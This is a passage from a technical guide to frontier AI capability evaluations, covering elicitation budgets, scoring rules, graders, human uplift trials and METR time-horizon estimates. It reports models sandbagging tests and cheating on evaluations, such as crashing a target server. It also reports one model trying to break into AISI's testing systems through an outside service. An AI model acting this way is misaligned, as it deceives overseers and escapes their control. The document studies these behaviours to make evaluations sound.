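|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.0 | Not crossed |
| 5 | 3.1 | Not crossed |
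| 10 | 4.9 | Not crossed |
| 21 | 8.0 | Crossed |
| 50 | 14.0 | Crossed |

In AISI's March tests, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so almost any attacker could afford the budget that changes this verdict.

The figure of 21 million tokens is much less certain than the change of verdict. A power curve can be drawn exactly through any two such points, so the fit is no evidence that the horizon follows one. If the horizon grew by the same number of hours with each doubling of the budget, it would reach 8 hours at 11 million tokens, and if it grew by the same amount with each extra token, at 26 million. Rounding adds uncertainty too, since with a lower horizon anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 hours and an upper one from 12 to 16, the power curve crosses 8 hours at between 16 and 28 million. But any continuous curve through AISI's two points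 must cross 8 hours between 2.5 and 50 million tokens.

The upper point is the weaker of the two because an estimate of 14 hours probably extends beyond the tasks that AISI had tested. In May, the longest task in its set was 12 hours and only six lasted 8 hours or more. Both points also describe the frontier as a whole, and an individual model may differ. AISI mentions one recent model whose horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours over the same range of budgets. That gives an exponent of 0.6, which implies that the model would need about 160 million tokens to reach 8 hours. This is three times the largest budget in the comparison, so the calculation is a reason to run a longer test but can't support a verdict by itself.

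### AISI's protocol and other ways to raise a score

A large computing budget helps little if the model has the wrong tools or misunderstands the task. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which AISI introduced in July 2025, provides a checklist for researchers. They first set a baseline, choose a type of analysis, and run a pilot. They then find and fix glaring failures, make sure the model is using its tools properly, and work through prompting techniques that might help. The checklist also has them keep test material out of development and report the techniques that failed, so that other researchers don't repeat them.

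As the previous section explains, evaluators need separate tasks for tuning and for the final score. NAAIMES, an international network of government testing bodies, recommends exploring two to five tasks by hand, using 70–80% for tuning, and keeping 20–30% for the final score (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). On a test of 100 tasks, this could leave 25 for the final score. If the model solves half of them, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, which is too imprecise for most verdicts. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of tasks matters more, so evaluators with a small test should probably keep a larger share for the final score, or swap the tuning and scoring sets and repeat the process.

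Fixing a model's failures can bias the result. METR (2024) separates spurious failures, such as a broken tool, from real limits on what the model can do. Evaluators should correct spurious failures even in the final test. They should try hard to overcome real limits during development, by improving the scaffold or training the model further, but should count any that remain in the final test against the model. Otherwise, they could keep helping the model with each test task until it passed.

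The main methods besides prompting and extra tokens are:

- **Tools.** A command line, a programming environment or internet access lets a model act on its ideas and check them. Several copies of a model can also criticise one another's work.
- **Further training.** Training on examples of similar tasks can bring out abilities that prompts don't reach. Attackers can do this if they have the model's weights (the numbers that define it) or if the developer sells a training service.
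- **Removing refusals.** A model that declines a request hasn't shown that it lacks the ability. In its cyber tests, AISI has had developers' misuse filters switched off to measure maximum capability, and calls this common practice.

AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as training the model with 5 to 20 times more compute.

A capability threshold calls for a test without refusals, which measures what the model can do. A test with the normal safeguards measures what an ordinary customer could get from it. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record which they used and why. Evaluators also need to read transcripts, because some refusals are subtle. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that software bugs and insufficient elicitation can also distort a pass rate.

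### Is the model trying?

All of this assumes that the model is trying to succeed. A model that recognises a test might fail on purpose (*sandbagging*), for example because it has learned that high scores lead to restrictions. Its score would still be a lower bound on its capability, but a larger budget wouldn't raise it. The curve would flatten early and look the same as that of a model that had reached its limit.

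Evaluators check for sandbagging in several ways. They read transcripts for remarks about being tested, or for promising approaches that the model dropped without a reason. They compare the model's results in obvious tests with its results in settings that look like ordinary use. They also look for odd patterns, such as a model failing easy tasks but solving harder ones of the same kind. They can also train the model further, because a score that jumps after a handful of examples suggests that the model already had the ability. In December 2025, AISI published an experiment that tested ten detection methods.

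None of these checks proves that a model made a full effort. NAAIMES warns that a model may know it is being tested without saying so, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that. A determination should therefore list full effort among its yes-or-no assumptions, with the evidence for it. If that assumption fails, the verdict becomes "cannot rule out".

### How much effort is enough?

Evaluators could match the resources of a particular attacker. This fits a misuse threshold, which is about what some group of people could do with the model, and it gives evaluators a stopping point. AISI considers an attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recommends writing down the match between attacker and elicitation before testing, so that evaluators can't choose a convenient attacker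 afterwards.

A test can match an attacker's resources only if someone specifies what they are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 75% on this point for promising to match the resources of the actors in its threat models, but noted that the developer hadn't specified those resources. Money is also an incomplete measure. An organised group can divide the work and continue for months, and a test that gives one agent one session doesn't represent that.

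If the pass mark is human expert performance, the experts and the AI need comparable budgets. METR (2026) points out that this comparison works only if evaluators express both budgets in the same unit, such as dollars. joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, cites a test of replicating AI research in which people scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, an 8-hour task costs $800 in expert time, which would pay for 80 average attempts at AISI's 50-million-token limit.

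Another approach is to keep raising the budget until the curve is flat, which avoids guessing about attackers. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" of this kind. But flatness is hard to establish. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as nearly flat if it rises by less than 0.3 points over the last doubling of the budget, a rate of 1 point per tenfold increase. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, one success during that doubling adds 0.2 points and two add 0.4, so a single attempt can determine whether the curve counts as nearly flat. Even if none of the 500 attempts succeeds during that doubling, the true rise could be as much as 0.6 points, at 95% confidence. A curve can also flatten because of a time limit or a poor scaffold. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens by the 0.3-point standard.

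Critics can fairly object that no real attacker has an unlimited budget. A capability that appears only after $10 million of computing is no help to an amateur, and a threshold that counts it would trigger safeguards against an attack nobody is going to attempt. The usual reply is that token prices fall. AISI mentions a model that used up to a billion tokens on one software task. At the prices in AISI's March tests, a billion tokens would cost at least $200, and if prices halved every year, the same run would cost an eighth as much after three years. The reply is strongest for a model that anyone can download, because nobody can withdraw it once it becomes cheap to run. It is weaker for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can retest it and restrict access.

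Evaluators could instead stop at an affordable budget and add an allowance for what they may have missed. The allowance would also cover improvements that no budget would reveal today. AISI's early description of its work, from 2024, lists new agent software, new tools and the opening of a training service among the developments that could call for a new test. The right size for the allowance is hard to choose. In the earlier GPT-4 Turbo example, a new scaffold raised success from 5% to 71%, a larger gain than any allowance a developer was likely to accept. An allowance based on older models will also tend to be too small, because newer ones gain more from extra compute. Testing again after a major change is more reliable, but it works only if the developer can still act on the result.

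The attacker's budget is the best basis for a verdict on a misuse threshold, provided that evaluators set it at what the attacker could afford by the end of the period the verdict covers. They should run at least some attempts above that budget to see whether a modest error in the estimate would matter. Cheaper methods can help evaluators decide where to spend the money. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces software that adds runs where results are uncertain and stops where they are stable. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using 20 runs of a million tokens each. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, so short runs can't replace long ones for testing whether a capability is absent.

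The published verdict should include the computing budget, as in "not crossed at up to 50 million tokens per attempt", and should appear with the full curve. If the curve is still rising at that budget and could plausibly reach the pass mark within the attacker's means, the verdict should be "cannot rule out".

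## Scoring rules, graders and the choice of outcome

To score the transcripts from a model's runs, evaluators have to decide what counts as a success, who or what marks the answers, and how to combine several attempts at the same task. An analyst can vary most of these decisions without running the model again, so they are the easiest assumptions to test. Trials with human participants are harder to revisit, because researchers have to choose what to record before the trial starts.

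### One set of attempts, several scores

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chances over k attempts are:

- at least one success: 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- success every time: pᵏ

As in the first section, a model that succeeds 10% of the time on every task has a 65% chance of solving each one at least once in ten attempts. A second model that succeeds 20% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest has the same 10% average. In ten attempts, it has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of solving each of the easier tasks at least once, so it solves only 45% of the whole set on average. With a pass mark of 50%, the first model passes and the second fails. Evaluators have to apply the formula to each task and then average the results, because applying it to the overall average gives too high a figure when success rates vary between tasks.

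Real agents' success rates vary widely across tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. One agent solved 34.4% of problems on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. If every problem had been equally hard for it, the last two figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. The gap between an agent's lowest and highest single-run scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so one run can't determine the verdict when the margin is that small.

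To estimate these scores from m stored attempts, c of them successful, Bjarnason and colleagues count the possible groups of k attempts:

- at least one success: 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)
- success every time: C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of m. With two successes in ten attempts, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no success, so the estimated chance of at least one success in five is 78%. Treating the observed 20% as the true probability would give 67%, and this method underestimates on average.

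The choice of scoring rule can also change which model looks more capable. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking work, a Gemini model and a Claude Opus model each tried 25 tasks eight times. The Gemini model solved 19 tasks at least once and the Opus model 17. But the Opus model solved six tasks on all eight attempts, and the Gemini model solved no task that consistently. A single model's score can also vary widely with the rule. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 office tasks, such as processing refunds. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 52% of its attempts, but it solved 89% of the tasks at least once and 11% every time.

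### Matching the rule to the threat

| Scoring rule | Threat it suits | 10% on every task | 20% on half, zero on half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | An attack where the first failure ends the attacker's chance | 10% | 10% |
| At least one success in ten | An attacker who can retry cheaply and recognise success | 65% | 45% |
| Success in both of two attempts | Work that must succeed repeatedly with nobody checking it | 1% | 2% |
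| Partial credit | A skilled person who could complete the missing steps | Depends on the steps | Depends on the steps |

An attacker looking for a software flaw on their own computer can try again as often as money allows. On a cyber test with ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, but it succeeded at least once in nine of the ten, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The second result is more relevant for this attacker.

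Evaluators usually make far fewer attempts than such an attacker could. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt will almost certainly fail ten times in a row, but the earlier example's attacker, who can make 2,000 attempts with $20,000, has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If the model lacks a necessary skill, 2,000 attempts may be no better than ten. Evaluators who see only ten failures can't tell which case applies, because ten failures are compatible with any success rate up to 26% at 95% confidence.

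An attack on a live network falls between the single-attempt rule and unlimited retries, because each failure may alert the defenders. Let d be the probability that a failed attempt ends the campaign. The attacker's overall chance of success, with no other limit on attempts, is:

p / (p + d(1 − p))

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success (p = 10%), the campaign's chance of eventually succeeding is 53% if one failure in ten ends it (d = 10%), 18% if half do, and 10% if every failure does. Evaluators who don't know how alert the defenders are can treat d as another input factor and report the range of results.

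Requiring a model to succeed on every attempt is the wrong scoring rule for most misuse, because it gives the lowest score and an attacker rarely needs consistency. The rule is more relevant to thresholds for replacing research staff, or for an AI system that operates for weeks without help. An agent that gets each of 20 necessary steps right 95% of the time, and can't repair its mistakes, finishes the whole sequence 36% of the time. An agent that can notice and repair its mistakes has a higher chance of finishing, so evaluators should test whole sequences where they can instead of multiplying the success rates of individual steps.

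Partial credit gives points for each step completed. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like the one on AISI's simulated network. Model A completes 24 steps in every run. Model B completes 16 steps in seven runs out of ten and all 32 in the other three. Partial credit gives A 75% and B 65%, although only B ever captures the network. B is more dangerous when used by an amateur acting alone, but A may be more dangerous when used by an expert who can do the last eight steps by hand. Partial credit can also give early warning, because it can rise while the completion rate is still zero.

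Some evaluators convert success rates into a level of difficulty. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* recommends plotting the success rate against task difficulty and finding where the curve falls to a preset rate, such as 10%. Suppose a model succeeds on 95%, 70%, 35%, 12% and 2% of attempts at levels one to five. With straight lines between the points, a preset rate of 10% puts the model at level 4.2, and 50% puts it at 2.6. If the threshold is level four, the model crosses it at the 10% rate but not at the 50% rate. The lower rate is more suitable when attackers can retry.

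### Graders

All these rules need a mark for each attempt. When a program can't check the answer, as with a laboratory plan, evaluators increasingly use another language model to grade it.

Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026), in *ASSERT*, measured how much the choice of grader and other settings can change the result of a safety audit. They had a language model play the user in 120 conversations designed to tempt GPT-5.5 into deceiving the user. A grader then checked each conversation against ten criteria. With GPT-5.5 as its own grader, 82% of the conversations passed. Regrading the same transcripts gave 81% to 83%, and running new conversations from the same scenarios gave 82% to 87%. Using Grok 4.3 as the grader gave 95%. Claude Opus 4.7 gave 80%, but it disagreed with GPT-5.5 on 26 of the 120 conversations, and only ten conversations failed under both graders.

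The audit of three models shows how the grader can change a ranking. The figures are the share of conversations that passed.

| Model under test | GPT-5.5 as grader | Claude Opus 4.7 as grader | Grok 4.3 as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 80% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 97% | 99% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50% | 67% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each ranked their own conversations first. The pass rate was about 80% when any plausible evidence was enough to fail a conversation, and above 90% when the grader needed direct proof.

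Fogliato and colleagues repeated the exercise for three other safety concepts. For responses to people in crisis, the elicitation method mattered most. The worst-case approach and a natural mixture gave pass rates more than 30 points apart, while changing the scoring rule moved the result by 8 points. For guessing people's sensitive characteristics, no change of grader, scoring rule or elicitation method moved the overall rate by more than about 6 points. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the factor that matters most in one test will matter most in the next. These audits measured how models behave, and the effects may differ in size when graders judge ability.

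In the main audit, a conversation failed if it violated any applicable criterion, so each extra criterion added another way for a grading error to fail a faultless conversation. If a grader wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time on each of ten criteria, and its errors are independent, it fails about 18% of faultless conversations. Such errors are more worrying in a dangerous-capability test, because evaluators may conclude that the model lacks an ability it has. If a plan must satisfy ten criteria and the grader wrongly rejects each one 5% of the time, again independently, it fails about 40% of sound plans.

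Adding graders helps less with a fixed pass mark than with a ranking. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had models from seven providers score 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures, such as optimism and clarity. On average, 34% of the variance in scores came from differences between the texts that the models agreed on, 33% from some models scoring consistently higher than others, and 32% from models reacting differently to particular texts. A consistently generous grader doesn't affect a ranking, because it raises every score, but it can lift a score over a pass mark. Averaging all seven models' scores gave reliable rankings, by the usual standard, for ten of the 13 measures, but reliable score levels for only five.

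The models disagreed even when their instructions were precise. For one measure, they had to count specific items, such as names, dates and amounts of money, and divide by the length of the text. Differences between texts that the models agreed on explained only 4% of the variance in that measure, compared with 74% for optimism. Boustanifar and Mansouri mainly used inexpensive models from late 2025, and found that newer frontier models disagreed less but still substantially.

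Evaluators need to know what kind of disagreement they have, because the remedies differ. AISI researchers provide a method in *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). Human experts and language models mark the same answers, and the analyst fits a statistical model of this form:

Score = baseline + grader + model under test + (grader × model) + question + (grader × question)

The "grader" term measures how generous each grader is in general. The "grader × model" term shows whether a grader favours particular models, such as those related to it, and the "grader × question" term shows whether graders disagree on particular questions. The analyst calculates these terms on an underlying scale and converts the result to marks from 1 to 10 using estimated cut-off points. The method also gives an uncertainty range for each term.

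In one worked example, a standard measure of agreement between graders was below zero, which normally suggests that the marks are worthless. Most of the disagreement came from human graders giving consistently higher marks. Once Dubois and colleagues adjusted for each grader's average generosity, agreement was much better. An evaluator can correct a steady difference like that and average away random noise, but needs a grader from another developer to deal with favouritism. The examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't measure how biased real graders are.

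For pass-or-fail marks, a simple correction is available if experts re-mark a sample:

True success rate = (marked rate − false-pass rate) / (correct-pass rate − false-pass rate)

In the made-up cyber test, the score was 44% and the pass mark was 50%. Suppose the experts find that the grader passes 80% of good answers and 5% of bad ones. The corrected score is then (0.44 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 52%, which is above the pass mark. But if the 80% comes from only 50 good answers, the real figure could be anywhere from about 69% to 91%, so the corrected score could fall on either side of the pass mark, from 45% to 61%. The sample has to include answers the grader failed, because some of them may be dangerous successes that it missed.

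### When the model cheats

A correct mark can still be misleading if the model cheated to get its answer. AISI's July 2026 study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. It found cheating attempts by every model it checked. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI used a language model to search the transcripts, and regards the rates as lower bounds because the search may have missed some cases. Asking the models wasn't a reliable alternative, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

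Those figures count attempts, most of which may not have affected a score. In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published the share of runs in which cheating produced a successful result. It was at least 0.1% to 0.3% for the types of cheating they found on two public benchmarks, and 4.8% on an internal cyber test. There, models cheated by crashing the target server with a flood of traffic instead of exploiting the flaw they were supposed to find.

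Whether the crash counts as cheating depends on the definition. Hamin and Edelman include any solution that exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the test works, even if no rule forbids it. By AISI's definition, the crash counts only if it was outside the task's scope or broke a rule. For a capability threshold, evaluators should also ask whether an attacker could do the same thing to a real target. Crashing a server would help someone who wants to take a hospital offline, but not someone who wants to steal its records. Looking up the answer to a published puzzle would not help either attacker.

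Evaluators can count cheating runs as failures, count them as successes, or discard them. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, with 40 honest successes, 48 honest failures and 12 successes by cheating.

| Treatment of the 12 runs | Score | Verdict at a 50% pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 40% | Not crossed |
| Discarded | 45% | Not crossed |
| Successes | 52% | Crossed |

Scoring cheating runs as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, although it may only have found a quicker way. Discarding those runs assumes that it would have succeeded as often as in its other runs, which is doubtful if models cheat mainly on hard tasks.

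The result depended heavily on how cheating was scored when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR's usual practice of counting cheating as failure gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

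The best remedy is to close the loophole that allowed the cheating and rerun the affected tasks. If that isn't possible, evaluators should report two scores, one counting cheating as failure and the other counting it as success. If both scores lead to the same verdict, the verdict doesn't depend on how evaluators treat the cheating they detected. If the scores fall on opposite sides of the pass mark, a test meant to rule out the capability hasn't done so.

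Some cheating is evidence of ability. AISI once misconfigured a cyber task, making it impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt failed, but AISI thinks it might have worked against weaker security. The attempt shouldn't count as a solution to the original task, but anyone assessing the model's cyber capabilities should take it into account.

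### Trials with people

For thresholds about helping novices, evaluators can measure the help directly by comparing people who have the AI model with people who don't. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. Participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

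The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The results look different for other outcomes:

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | Ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
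| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | P = 0.025 |
| A typical task of this kind, pooled estimate | – | – | Ratio 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The group with AI models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Someone could cite the first row to report no effect or the third to report a benefit. The first row should take priority because Hong and colleagues registered it as the main outcome before the trial began. The third is weaker evidence than its P value suggests because it excludes people who dropped out or missed sessions, and making several comparisons raises the chance of a false positive. If AI help had no effect, five independent tests would still produce at least one P value below 0.05 in 23% of trials.

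The pooled estimate uses data from all five tasks, so it is less affected by the small number of people who finished. It gives an 85.5% probability that the models helped, but Hong and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance. Its interval suggests that an improvement of more than 2.6-fold is unlikely, but includes both a doubling and no benefit.

The null result on the main outcome rules out even less. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 19% without AI models and 40% with them, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual approximation, the effect of the AI models was somewhere between lowering the success rate by 9 percentage points and raising it by 6. The made-up regulator in the first section could accept a rise of only 0.05 percentage points in each attacking group's chance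 of success. At the trial's success rates, detecting an effect that small would take more than three million participants. A trial can rule out a large effect, but whether a small one matters depends on the risk model.

Hong and colleagues also chose what counted as success. After the study, but before they knew who had been in which group, they lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of the original amount because of limits in the materials they had supplied. They couldn't have done this to favour one group, but the lower mark could still have changed how many people passed.

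The result also depends on how well the participants used the models. They had four hours of general training, and 40% of those with AI models never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their findings to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models, and the models they tested are now more than a year old. The trial is good evidence about what novices could do with the models of mid-2025, but it can't support a "not crossed" verdict for a model released in late 2026.

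Earlier trials are now mainly of historical interest. According to Hong and colleagues, most public studies, including OpenAI's from 2024, asked people to plan laboratory work or find information, and did not test whether they could carry out the work. Hands-on studies, including one that Anthropic reported in 2025, were rare, and were brief or had at most ten participants. If all five people in one group of a ten-person trial fail, the group's true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Grading written plans can reveal an effect with fewer people, because everyone gets a score, but a better plan doesn't necessarily lead to a finished product.

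### What counts as expert level

A trial of this kind includes its own comparison group. When a threshold instead refers to "expert level", evaluators must choose which people represent experts, and that choice can move the threshold further than any change to the model's score.

The expert baseline depends first on which experts answer which questions. Suppose a biology test covers five specialities equally, and experts answer 80% of questions correctly in their own field and 20% in the others. An expert who takes the whole test scores 32%, but if each expert answers only questions in their own field, the group scores 80%. A model that scores 50% is therefore above expert level by the 32% baseline and well below it by the 80% baseline. The 80% baseline is the better comparison for an organised group that can hire specialists, and the 32% baseline is better for a lone expert working outside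 their field.

Motivation can have a similar effect. If experts give up on a quarter of the questions because they are paid by the hour, and answer 60% of the rest correctly, they score 45%. A bonus for correct answers might bring them closer to 60%, and the same model would then fall below them. Evaluators should report how they paid people, how much time they allowed and how many attempts people abandoned. Failed attempts also affect tests that use human working times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including them raised models' estimated time horizons by 28–47%.

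The number of experts affects the precision of their average. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of ten experts has a standard error of nearly 5 points, and a comparison with the model should include that uncertainty. The problem is worse if the threshold is the best human score, which tends to rise as more experts are tested. With an average of 50% and a roughly normal spread, the best of ten experts will score about 73%, and the best of 40 about 82%. A developer could therefore raise its threshold by 9 points just by recruiting 30 more experts. A fixed percentile avoids this, although estimating a high percentile takes many experts.

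People and models also need the same scoring rule and the same grader. If a model gets credit for one success in ten attempts, an expert with a single attempt isn't a fair reference. Dubois and colleagues cite research in which language-model graders preferred machine-written answers to human ones. That bias would lower the experts' score and make the model seem closer to the threshold than it is. Evaluators can check for it by having human specialists grade a sample of expert and model answers without knowing who wrote which.

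## Worked case: estimates of how long a task AI can complete

METR estimates models' time horizons, meaning how long a task they can complete with a given probability, rather than comparing them with a single expert score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with a probability of 50%. METR publishes its code and results, so its own staff and outsiders have been able to recalculate the horizons under different assumptions. Much of that work concerns Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest measured horizon in March 2026.

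### How METR calculates a horizon

The version of the task suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people from about a second to 30 hours. For most tasks, METR paid professionals to do the work and took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts (for example, 2 hours if the times were 1 and 4 hours). For 29% of tasks, it had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate.

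Each model attempts each task six to eight times. METR then assumes that the probability of success p falls with the human time t along this curve:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

As in item response theory, σ turns a number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that maximise the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the curve predicts the results:

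Σ w [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]

S is the share of successful attempts at a task. The weight w is 1/√n for each task in a family of n similar tasks, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

METR uses a bootstrap to calculate the error bar. It randomly samples task families, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve. Repeating this many times gives a range of horizons. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

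The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 719 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Their ratio is 10.3, so the slope β is ln 4 / ln 10.3, or about 0.6. With that slope, the curve predicts 98% success on one-minute tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks, the longest in the suite.

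The two horizons aren't independent measurements, because both come from a single curve described by only two numbers, h and β. A model can also succeed reliably on some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and fail reliably on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

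### Why a better record can give a shorter horizon

In March 2026, METR changed every failure in Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

The cause is the logarithm in the fitting formula. A failure where the curve predicts 50% success lowers the log-likelihood by 0.7, but a failure where it predicts 99.9% lowers it by 6.9. Models do occasionally fail trivial tasks, and the large penalty for those failures makes the fitted curve shallower, so that it predicts less success on short tasks. A shallower curve also reaches 50% at a longer task length, and there are few long tasks in the data to correct this. Once METR removed the failures on easy tasks, the slope rose from about 0.6 to above 0.9. The old and new curves cross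 at five to six hours, so the new one is higher for shorter tasks and lower for longer ones.

If the threshold were 10 hours, the model would cross it with its real record but not with the better one. A developer could therefore move its model below the threshold by fixing a trivial fault, without making the model any less capable.

### METR's changes, one by one

The March analysis covers several other choices. The percentages compare each change with METR's standard method.

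| Change | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting an error in the fitting program | Up to 20% lower for recent models | Generally higher |
| Another curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others | Lower for most recent models |
| Correcting for noise in human times | Roughly 25–40% lower for Opus 4.6 | Perhaps 20% higher |
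| Capping human times at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models | Little change |
| Equal task weights, or no very short tasks | Less than 10% either way | Less than 10% either way |

The error was a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve too shallow. METR corrected it on 3 March.

METR tried eleven other ways of relating success to task length. One multiplied all the predictions by 0.995, to allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. Another gave every model the same slope. To compare them, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and measured how well each curve predicted the missing results. The shared slope predicted them best, and it puts the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 8.4 hours. This suggests that the standard estimate of 12 hours depends a good deal on a slope that the data can't determine well.

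Restricting the test to private tasks guards against a model having seen the answers in training. About 15% of the tasks are public, and removing them cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the drop came from five machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR's checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The high scores therefore seem genuine, but five tasks out of 228 can evidently change a horizon by hours.

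The hardest correction is for noise in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are more likely than others to be overestimates, so a model that succeeds on those tasks gets credit for longer tasks than it completed. METR can't remove the noise, but it can add more and measure the effect. Adding the same amount again raised the horizon of Opus 4.6 by about half on average, so METR extrapolated backwards to a noise-free value of 7 hours 38 minutes. The extra noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon, so METR can't rule out any correction between zero and 60%.

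METR considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. The bootstrap measures this uncertainty. For Opus 4.6, its interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, and the upper limit is more than five times the estimate. The bootstrap does not cover the choice of curve or errors in the human times. METR found that reasonable alternatives mostly give estimates within the interval, but estimates can differ greatly and still fall within an interval this wide.

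### The combinations METR tried

Most of these tests change one thing at a time, but METR also tested combinations of the curve, the task set and the correction for noise for Opus 4.6. It published the corrected horizons with the percentage changes, so the uncorrected horizons can be calculated by division. The table gives all 16 results, in hours.

| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, noise corrected | Private tasks | Private tasks, noise corrected |
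|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Standard with a 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Same slope for every model | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Weibull (from survival analysis) | 11.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

Suppose the threshold is 6 hours. The standard result is 12 hours, and the model still crosses the threshold if the analyst changes any single assumption. But it falls short if the analyst uses only private tasks and either corrects for noise, whatever the curve, or uses the shared slope. Five of the 16 results are below the threshold, and changing one assumption at a time would miss all of them.

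With an 8-hour threshold, the model crosses only if the analyst uses all the tasks and doesn't correct for noise. The choice of curve never changes the verdict. The made-up three-factor test had the same pattern, so the indices for the verdict are the same. The task set and the correction each explain a third of the verdict's variance on their own, and their interaction explains the remaining third.

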